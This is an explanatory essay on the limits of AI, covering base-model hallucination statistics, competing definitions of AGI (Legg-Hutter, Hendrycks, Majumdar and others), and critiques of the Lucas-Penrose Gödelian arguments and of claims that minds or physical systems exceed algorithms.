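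Kalai and colleagues expect errors in base models, which have only been trained to imitate a large body of text, the first stage of training. Their argument is statistical, so unlike the diagonal argument, it gives an estimate of how often the errors occur. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. Turing devised a method for estimating what a sample has left out, and Kalai and colleagues use it to estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training data from the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

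A missing birthday is not a blind spot in the sense of computability theory, because one more document could supply it.

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, a guess that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so a model should expect to gain from guessing only when it is more than 90% confident.

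The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question, which it calls the hallucination rate. The table's September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October figures from the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

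| Model | Developer | Report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, not out of all the answers it gives. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and abstain on about 16. At a rate of 4%, it would answer about two wrongly and abstain on about 38.

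The diagonal theorem applies to all these models because they are all computable, so it cannot explain why their rates differ so much. The rates also rise and fall between versions. OpenAI's fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with its stronger successor, Carbon.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate of the November models in the table, yet it answered a larger share of factual questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

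## Is a clear concept of AGI missing?

People had published exact definitions, including a mathematical formula in 2007, long before Keller complained in an essay that the debate about AGI lacks a clear concept of it. But they had not agreed on one, and they still haven't. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a survey had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago, and that the same system can count as AGI under one current definition and not under another.

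In a typical exchange in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The choice matters for Keller's argument, because computability theory excludes some of these definitions and leaves others untouched.

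### A score over every computable task

Keller's own definition, the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data, is clear enough. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, cover a similarly enormous range of tasks, but they grade an agent's performance instead of requiring success every time. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess, for example, is an environment that shows the board after each move and pays a reward for winning. The formula is

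Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms are:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
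- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

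To see how the formula treats specialists, suppose that only three environments existed, with the invented complexities below.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Find the way out of a maze | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Win at chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. The generalist scores about 0.108, over a hundred times as much, despite being very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score below a very simple program that just keeps statistics on which action has brought reward after each observation.

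The weights also limit how much failure in a single environment can lower an agent's score. An agent that fails completely in one environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits loses at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ from its score, whereas the same failure disqualifies it under Keller's definition.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, starts with the weights in the formula, and updates them as observations arrive, much as Solomonoff's predictor does. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI gets the most reward on average, though not in every environment.

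No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices. A program can approach the predictions of Levin's version of Solomonoff's predictor through successive estimates, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can do the same for the choices of AIXI as originally defined. One reason is that it can be impossible to find out whether two actions have exactly the same expected reward. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can ignore such ties. Leike and Hutter showed that a program can approach this agent's choices in the limit if the formula's treatment of environments that might end is also changed.

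For any margin, however small, some ordinary program scores within that margin of AIXI. Since the rewards have a fixed ceiling, nearly all of AIXI's score comes from some finite number of steps. For any fixed number of steps, the best policy is a finite table of what to do in each situation, which a program can store. But finding the program is difficult, because no algorithm can work out such tables for every number of steps.

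On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, AIXI has the highest score of all agents, computable or not. Even if people could do things no algorithm can, some program could still match their score, unless they had the maximum score. Legg and Hutter doubt that people would score very highly, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the formula's appeal to simplicity, which leaves the weights in need of another justification. The complexity of an environment also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe it, so the choice of language can change the ranking of real agents. No algorithm can compute the score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg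 and Veness, 2011) looks for a practical substitute.

That last problem does not make the concept unclear. Legg and Hutter compare it with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence exactly, as one without any significant regularity, although no test can check for every regularity. Practical tests look for many regularities and may miss one. The same is true of Keller's definition, since nobody could check an agent on every computable pattern.

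### Human-level definitions

Most definitions in use set a much lower bar. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects because current models already beat people at many things.

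They set a separate standard for superintelligence, which would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify the date because a group with later technology might build a superintelligence first and let it do the work.

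"Median human level" still doesn't specify which humans. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that an earlier Google DeepMind framework compares systems with skilled people. A system reaches "competent AGI" by beating half of them and "expert AGI" by beating 90%. The median skilled person can be a much higher standard than the median person. For example, a system that knows no Hungarian matches the median person worldwide, who also knows none, but is well below the median Hungarian translator.

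*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reference point, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The list covers ten areas, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI. The tests resemble those psychologists give to people. For long-term memory storage, for instance, a tester might ask the system to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before.

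| Area (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are from October 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra, and are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The equal weighting is a choice, and it means that a system that stores no new long-term memories cannot score above 90, even if it is better at mathematics than anyone alive.

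*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored psychologists' concept of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this correlation with a general factor, *g*. But *g* describes how abilities vary together across many people, so it doesn't directly supply a threshold that a single machine could cross.

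Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already proposed that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. A system could score 100 points on the Hendrycks standard without knowing how to run a warehouse, and one that failed the memory tests could still run many businesses.

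Economic definitions are also sensitive to small changes of wording. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts predate the models of 2026, but a gap of 69 years between two similar milestones suggests that respondents were reacting to the wording as well as to the technology.

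### A relation between five things

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, thinks one-line definitions cannot work. "Human-level" fails because people differ and no standard list of human tasks exists. "Able to solve any problem" fails because "any problem" includes the halting problem. Narrowing the range of problems avoids this, but then the choice of problems does all the work. Majumdar's alternative is to treat AGI as a relation between five things:

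- the system
- the task family, meaning the tasks that count
- the task distribution, meaning how often each task comes up
- the performance measure, meaning how to score an attempt
- the budget, meaning how much computing power, memory, data, time and outside help the system may use

Majumdar then lists nine conditions that the system must meet relative to the other four. The breadth condition, for example, is that the system reaches a given score on at least a given share of the tasks drawn from the distribution. Other conditions concern learning, transferring skills to new tasks, using tools, and knowing how likely it is to succeed. Without the other four items, Majumdar concludes, the statement that a system is an AGI is undefined, neither true nor false. (Majumdar also argues that no algorithm can certify that a system meets the conditions.)

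Suppose that breadth requires success on 95% of tasks, and that an office assistant handles every written request correctly but fails at every phone call.

| Workplace | Written requests | Phone calls | Success rate | Broad enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records office | 99% | 1% | 99% | Yes |
| Call centre | 10% | 90% | 10% | No |

The assistant is the same in both rows. Majumdar proves the general point with a more extreme pair of distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly.

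Majumdar goes further and says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can end a system's status as AGI. The proof does not support this, because it shifts more weight onto failed tasks than the breadth condition allows, which can take a large change. In the records office, phone calls would have to rise from 1% to more than 5% before the assistant failed. An arbitrarily small change is enough only when a system is already at the threshold.

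"Undefined" also seems too strong a word for ordinary claims about AGI. An employer who asks for good French has not specified a task distribution either, and applicants mostly understand what the job requires. But Majumdar is right that two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, if they have different tasks in mind. The more careful definitions supply most of the missing details. Hendrycks and colleagues name the ten areas and weight them equally. Legg and Hutter include all computable environments, weight them by simplicity, measure performance by expected reward, and allow an unlimited budget.

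### General or universal?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember and search enough positions.

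Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he held that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

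LeCun gave a considered reply in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026). They deny that people are general even in Hassabis's sense. They argue that, given the limits of human lifespan and memory, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

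Hassabis is right to separate the two ideas, but the theoretical claim about learning conflates them. A Turing machine can *run* any program it is given. Finding the right program from data is a different ability, and Gold's theorem shows that no algorithm can do that for every computable pattern, however much time, memory and data it has. So if brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, they cannot learn everything computable from examples. They can still be taught any single computable task in the weaker sense of following a program's instructions, as a patient person with enough paper can.

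Goldfeder and colleagues overreach in the other direction. They call human-level definitions of AGI inconsistent because, they argue, a definition that covers only some tasks is not truly general. But something can be called general without covering everything, as a general store is. They also reject definitions that do cover everything as infeasible, which leaves no possible use for the word "general".

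The second objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average when all possible problems count equally. For example, there are eight sequences of three bits, and any rule for guessing the third bit from the first two is right for exactly four of them. The theorem holds only if every problem gets equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern. The Legg–Hutter score gives simple environments more weight, so some agents score higher than others.

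LeCun and Keller use much the same strict idea of generality. Keller holds that people meet this standard and so must be capable of more than any algorithm. LeCun thinks people fall short of it, a view that doesn't require them to have special powers and better fits what is known about human memory and lifespan.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They don't specify how to decide which tasks are useful, so their definition has the kind of gap Majumdar complains about.

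### Is human-level AI already here?

In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. They work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth across many areas combined with solid performance in each. They say it does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superintelligence. No person is perfect or has mastered every task, yet people count as generally intelligent. The four also argue that a body is not necessary, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

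Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty and count the first two as met. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a March 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.

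The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. AI has since made some progress on this. The results that Genewein and colleagues list for 2026 include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing.

Hassabis, by contrast, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took a position between the two. The Decoder reports that Vinyals would probably have called today's models AGI if shown them seven years earlier, but objected that they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. The results of 2026 weaken the objection about breakthroughs more than the one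 about learning from experience.

Better evidence would not fully settle whether current systems are AGI, because the answer depends partly on the definition. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several families of definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on psychological tests or the speed of learning. Under economic definitions, the result was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Newer models might change some of these results, but a system can pass one kind of test and fail another as long as the tests measure different things.

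### Which definitions does computability theory exclude?

The table compares the definitions by asking whether any algorithm could meet them.

| Definition | What it requires | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Keller | Discovering every computable regularity | Yes |
| Maximum Legg–Hutter score (AIXI) | The best possible average over all computable environments | The exact maximum is; scores as close to it as one likes are not |
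| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | No, unless people exceed algorithms |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything | No, unless people exceed algorithms |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas | No, unless people exceed algorithms |
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No, unless people exceed algorithms |
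| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning to outdo people at anything they can do, and other useful tasks | No, unless people exceed algorithms or the useful tasks include uncomputable ones |
| Majumdar | Nine conditions, relative to chosen tasks and resources | Depends on the tasks chosen |

Most of the dispute depends on how general intelligence is defined. Even if Keller and the San Diego authors agreed about every answer a language model has given, Keller would still deny that the model is generally intelligent, because some computable pattern is beyond its abilities. The San Diego authors would reply that the same is true of every person.

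The human-level rows depend on whether human thought exceeds what algorithms can do, which defining AGI cannot settle. Even if it does, that would rule out human-level AI only if the extra ability made a difference on the tasks that count toward human level. Some program could still pass any fixed, finite test, because some program stores the right answers. The extra ability would have to show up in open-ended work, such as finding new mathematical proofs, where Keller looks for it.

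## Do human minds or physical systems exceed what algorithms can do?

The diagonal argument sets limits on what programs can do, but these limits separate people from machines only if people are not subject to them. Keller assumes that people are not, and calls this assumption the Creativity Hypothesis. Others have tried to prove it, most famously from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if this argument works, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle.

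### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the argument its classic form. Reduced to steps, the reasoning of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, is:

1. A machine has a fixed, finite stock of starting assumptions and types of operation.
2. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, so the statements the machine can output as true are the theorems of a formal system.
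3. If the system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, which amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in the system".
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
6. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but that produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine with a built-in operation that adds Gödel sentences indefinitely. Because a finite rule generates the whole series, the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence. Random choices don't help either, as long as the machine chooses only between valid steps, because it can still prove only theorems of the same system.

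Turing had discussed this kind of objection in 1950. He thought that beating one machine was a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer correctly and nobody could beat all machines at once. Lucas replies that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. Any difference, however trivial, would show that they are not the same. This is a fair reply if step 4 is true.

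### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

Gödel's theorem shows that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. This does not directly establish step 4. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument, that the machine can prove this conditional too. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, a person must also know that the system is consistent. The machine cannot prove that, and the person may not be able to either.

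The gap is easier to see with halting programs. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his paper, Lucas (2003) grants that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. The program *s*, described earlier, takes a program's code as input and searches for it in a list meant to contain only programs that never stop on their own code. It stops if it finds the code there. If the list is correct, *s* never stops on its own code and is missing from the list. If the list wrongly includes *s*, *s* does stop. So someone who cannot vouch for the list cannot be sure that *s* never stops on its own code.

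Checking whether a system of axioms is consistent can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number passes a certain mechanical check. If some number failed, one could prove this from the axioms by simple calculation, which would contradict the added statement. So the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true when Koellner wrote, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent. Any unproved statement of the same form gives a similar example.

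Lucas could reply that minds can *in principle* judge the consistency of any system, given enough time, but this assumes that minds can solve the halting problem. For any program *p*, arithmetic plus the axiom that *p* never stops is consistent exactly when *p* never stops, so anyone who could judge every system's consistency could also tell whether any program stops. As Koellner observes, nobody can assume this ability in an argument meant to prove that minds exceed machines.

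Lucas argues that people contradict themselves but treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. He adds that a truly inconsistent system would prove every statement, while people are selective about what they assert. He concludes that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

Perhaps it can. But suppose someone gives Lucas a billion lines of code and tells him they describe his own mathematical reasoning. His confidence in his reasoning extends to the code only if he knows that the description is accurate.

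### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than the people who later used his theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, or both. By "absolutely" he meant that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them.

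Koellner sets out the reasoning for an idealised mind, which has unlimited time and proves only truths. Suppose some formal system proves exactly the same statements as this mind. Then the system proves only truths, so it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Neither the system nor the mind can therefore prove the true statement that the system is consistent. If no such system exists, the mind surpasses every machine.

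Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. He did not think he could prove this, but hoped someone would after clearing up the paradoxes about concepts such as truth.

He also saw a possibility that Paul Benacerraf raised against Lucas in 1967: the mind might be equivalent to a machine without being able to know which one. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later made this exact. They worked with a set of axioms about what an idealised mind can prove. The axioms are very generous, since this mind knows every truth of pure logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner reports their results:

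| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine does this | Yes |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows does this | No |

In the same way, one can know that some ticket has won the lottery without knowing which ticket won. Lucas's reasoning rules out only the last row. These axioms seem to cover everything Lucas assumes, but nobody can use them to prove that the mind surpasses machines.

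The debate is about an idealised mind because humans will write down only finitely many theorems before they die out, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it.

### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. He supposed that mathematicians use some algorithm to judge what is true. If they knew the algorithm and knew that it was sound (that it accepts only truths), they could see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot accept it. So the algorithm would have to be too complicated or obscure for them to recognise as sound. Penrose found this unbelievable, because mathematicians do not accept rules they cannot understand, and they break a proof into steps until each is obvious.

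A person can find each step of a proof obvious without knowing what process makes it seem so. Fluent English speakers notice at once that "the red big house" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) describes a similar position as the natural one for a defender of AI: some sound system captures our reasoning, but that system cannot demonstrate its own soundness.

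*Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose's book of 1994, contains a new argument that tries to avoid the question of which machine we are. Imagine a mathematician who reasons as follows:

1. She assumes that she is equivalent to a formal system F.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound. So she concludes that F is sound, and that it stays sound if she adds her assumption to it. Call the enlarged system F′.
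3. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ contains everything she can conclude from her assumption, and a sound system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not equivalent to F. She can repeat the reasoning for any other system.

Step 2 assumes she knows that all her reasoning is sound, including her reasoning about her own soundness. This assumption leads to a contradiction even when no machine is involved. Consider the sentence "She can never establish this sentence". If she could establish it, it would be true, because her reasoning is sound, and then she could not establish it. So she can never establish it, which means the sentence is true. But because she knows her reasoning is sound, she can follow this argument herself and thereby establish the sentence. Koellner notes that Gödel, Richard Montague and others proved that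 theories of what a mind can prove become inconsistent in this way under fairly general conditions.

Any exact version of Penrose's argument therefore needs rules that block the paradox. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests the argument in DTK, a system with such rules, and finds it invalid. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted there.

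Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend two steps of Penrose's argument that Koellner rejects, but still find the argument partly inconclusive. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

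### Machines that make mistakes

Turing responded differently to these theorems. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. Gödel's theorem limits a machine whose outputs are all theorems of one consistent system, but a machine that guesses and is sometimes wrong need not meet that condition. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes a later remark in which Turing called mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's ability to find a new method.

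Lucas considers a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He argues that Gödel's method still applies to this machine because it follows definite rules. A very simple program shows why his argument is wrong.

A program can start by labeling every other program "never stops", then run them all in parallel and change the label of any that stops. Each label changes at most once, and the final label is always correct. This does not solve the halting problem, because the program cannot determine, in general, which of its "never stops" labels are final. But those final labels do not form an enumerable set, and in a footnote, Lucas relies on the machine's additions forming one.

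The Gödel sentence of a system is true exactly when a search for a contradiction in that system never stops. So the program in effect accepts the Gödel sentence of every system from the start and takes back only the false ones.

The machine does this by guessing, whereas a mathematician has better reasons for trusting arithmetic than that no contradiction has turned up yet. But Lucas admits that people can't be completely certain arithmetic is consistent either, and says they would revise it if a contradiction appeared. If people may hold beliefs provisionally, machines may too, and Gödel's theorem no longer distinguishes between them.

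### Solving some cases and solving all of them

In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, Keller argues that humans can do things algorithms cannot. His evidence is that people do mathematics and write programs, which he counts among the tasks that are provably not computable.

This argument confuses solving many cases of a problem with having a method that solves every case. The theorems rule out an algorithm that solves every case, but algorithms can solve as many individual cases as people can. For example, a halting tester that may answer "don't know" can settle infinitely many cases without ever being wrong.

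People have also settled many mathematical questions and left others open, and they have no procedure that guarantees an answer to every question. An algorithm that checks all possible proofs from a set of axioms, in order of length, will eventually find a proof of every theorem that anyone has proved from those axioms. This would take absurdly long, but Keller's claim is about what is possible in principle. No algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, and nobody has shown that people can.

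Programming is no different. No algorithm writes a correct program for every exact description of a task, and no human programmer does either.

A longer record of human success would not help Keller, because a program with stored answers could match any finite record. To show that people exceed algorithms, one would need reason to think that people could solve an endless range of cases that no single algorithm covers. The Creativity Hypothesis is the claim that they could, so it cannot also be the evidence for it.

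### The spectral gap

Keller also appeals to physics, citing *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, in which Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf (2015) proved that no algorithm can answer a certain question about quantum materials. He infers from this and similar results that physical systems "are not bound to the restrictions of computability".

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Cubitt and his colleagues considered a square grid of particles in which every particle interacts with its neighbours according to the same rules. As the grid grows without limit, the gap may stay above some fixed positive size or shrink to zero. They proved that no algorithm can determine which will happen for every set of interaction rules. The proof encodes a Turing machine in the rules so that the answer depends on whether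 the machine stops.

For any finite grid, an algorithm can calculate the energies as accurately as one likes. The undecidable question is about what happens in the limit of infinite size, and every crystal and every brain is finite. (The limit is still useful to physicists, because a large sample often behaves much like an infinite one. The theorem means that it need not: a gap could be absent at every size anyone has examined and appear at a larger one.)

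Keller's inference has a deeper problem, which would remain even if infinite grids existed. A question about a system can be undecidable even if the system does nothing uncomputable. For example, a short table determines every step a Turing machine takes, yet no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever stops. By Keller's reasoning, Turing machines would not be bound by the limits of computability either.

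### Triggers from outside the program

Keller uses the name "proteon", after Proteus, the shape-changing Greek god, for a system that no single algorithm or exact theory can completely describe. He thinks people are proteons and that engineers could build others. He suggests giving a system productive functions, such as the "diagonal plus one" recipe, and letting a physical process outside the program's control trigger them. He compares this process to the causes of mutations in organisms.

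Whether this takes the system beyond algorithms depends on where the triggers come from. If a second program produces them, the two programs together are just a larger algorithm.

Suppose instead that chance produces the triggers. An algorithm can go through every finite sequence of triggers and compute the list of functions the system would have after each one. Merging these lists gives a single list of every function the system could reach by applying its recipes. That list also has a diagonal function, so the system has a blind spot. Keller should accept this, because he treats the random numbers in an ordinary learning algorithm as part of its data and concludes that they do not remove its blind spots.

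In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a more general result about chance. In effect, if a Turing machine that can toss coins has any positive probability of computing a particular function correctly on all inputs, then an ordinary algorithm can compute that function.

The proof is simple when the probability of success is more than one half. For a given input, an ordinary program tries all sequences of tosses and adds up the probability of the sequences that lead to each answer. Only the right answer's total can pass one half, and it eventually does. If the probability of success is smaller, fixing some finite series of opening tosses raises it above one half, and we can write those tosses into the program.

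The theorem has three limits:

- The coin must be fair, or have a bias that an algorithm can compute. If the probability of heads were an uncomputable number, a machine could learn more and more of its digits by counting heads.
- The task must have one right answer for each input. If the task is to write any endless sequence of 0s and 1s that no program prints, tossing a coin succeeds with probability 1, although no algorithm can do it at all.
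- The theorem does not cover speed. A machine that tosses coins might still be faster than one that doesn't.

Coin tosses can therefore make a system's behavior impossible for any algorithm to predict. But they do not help the system find a particular pattern that algorithms cannot find, which Keller's definition of general intelligence requires.

The triggers could also come from the surroundings. Keller mentions a conventional AI that a team of human programmers keeps modifying, and says the combination can be regarded as generally intelligent. Any power beyond algorithms would then belong to the programmers, so the question is again whether people have such power. More generally, outside triggers get around the theorem only if something in nature is uncomputable in a way that randomness is not.

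### Is anything in nature uncomputable?

According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, no physical process computes more than a Turing machine can. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a well-known version, the principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*). He found that a Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

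Quantum computers do not refute the thesis. A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's results to any desired accuracy, though it may take far longer. The results are random, and the 1956 theorem applies to randomness with computable probabilities. Penrose therefore looks for his uncomputable process in a future theory that would connect quantum mechanics with gravity.

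The thesis is a conjecture about nature, as Landgrebe and Smith stress, and logic alone cannot prove it. Ord and Kieu discuss an imaginary machine that takes its first step in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth and so on. After one second it has completed infinitely many steps, so it can report whether any given Turing machine ever stops. They also describe imaginary neural networks whose connection strengths have infinitely many exact digits. Such networks could compute every function on the natural numbers, since the digits could encode any infinite list of answers. Neither idea is contradictory, but nobody knows how to build a machine that speeds up forever, and noise in a real brain would drown out all but the first few digits.

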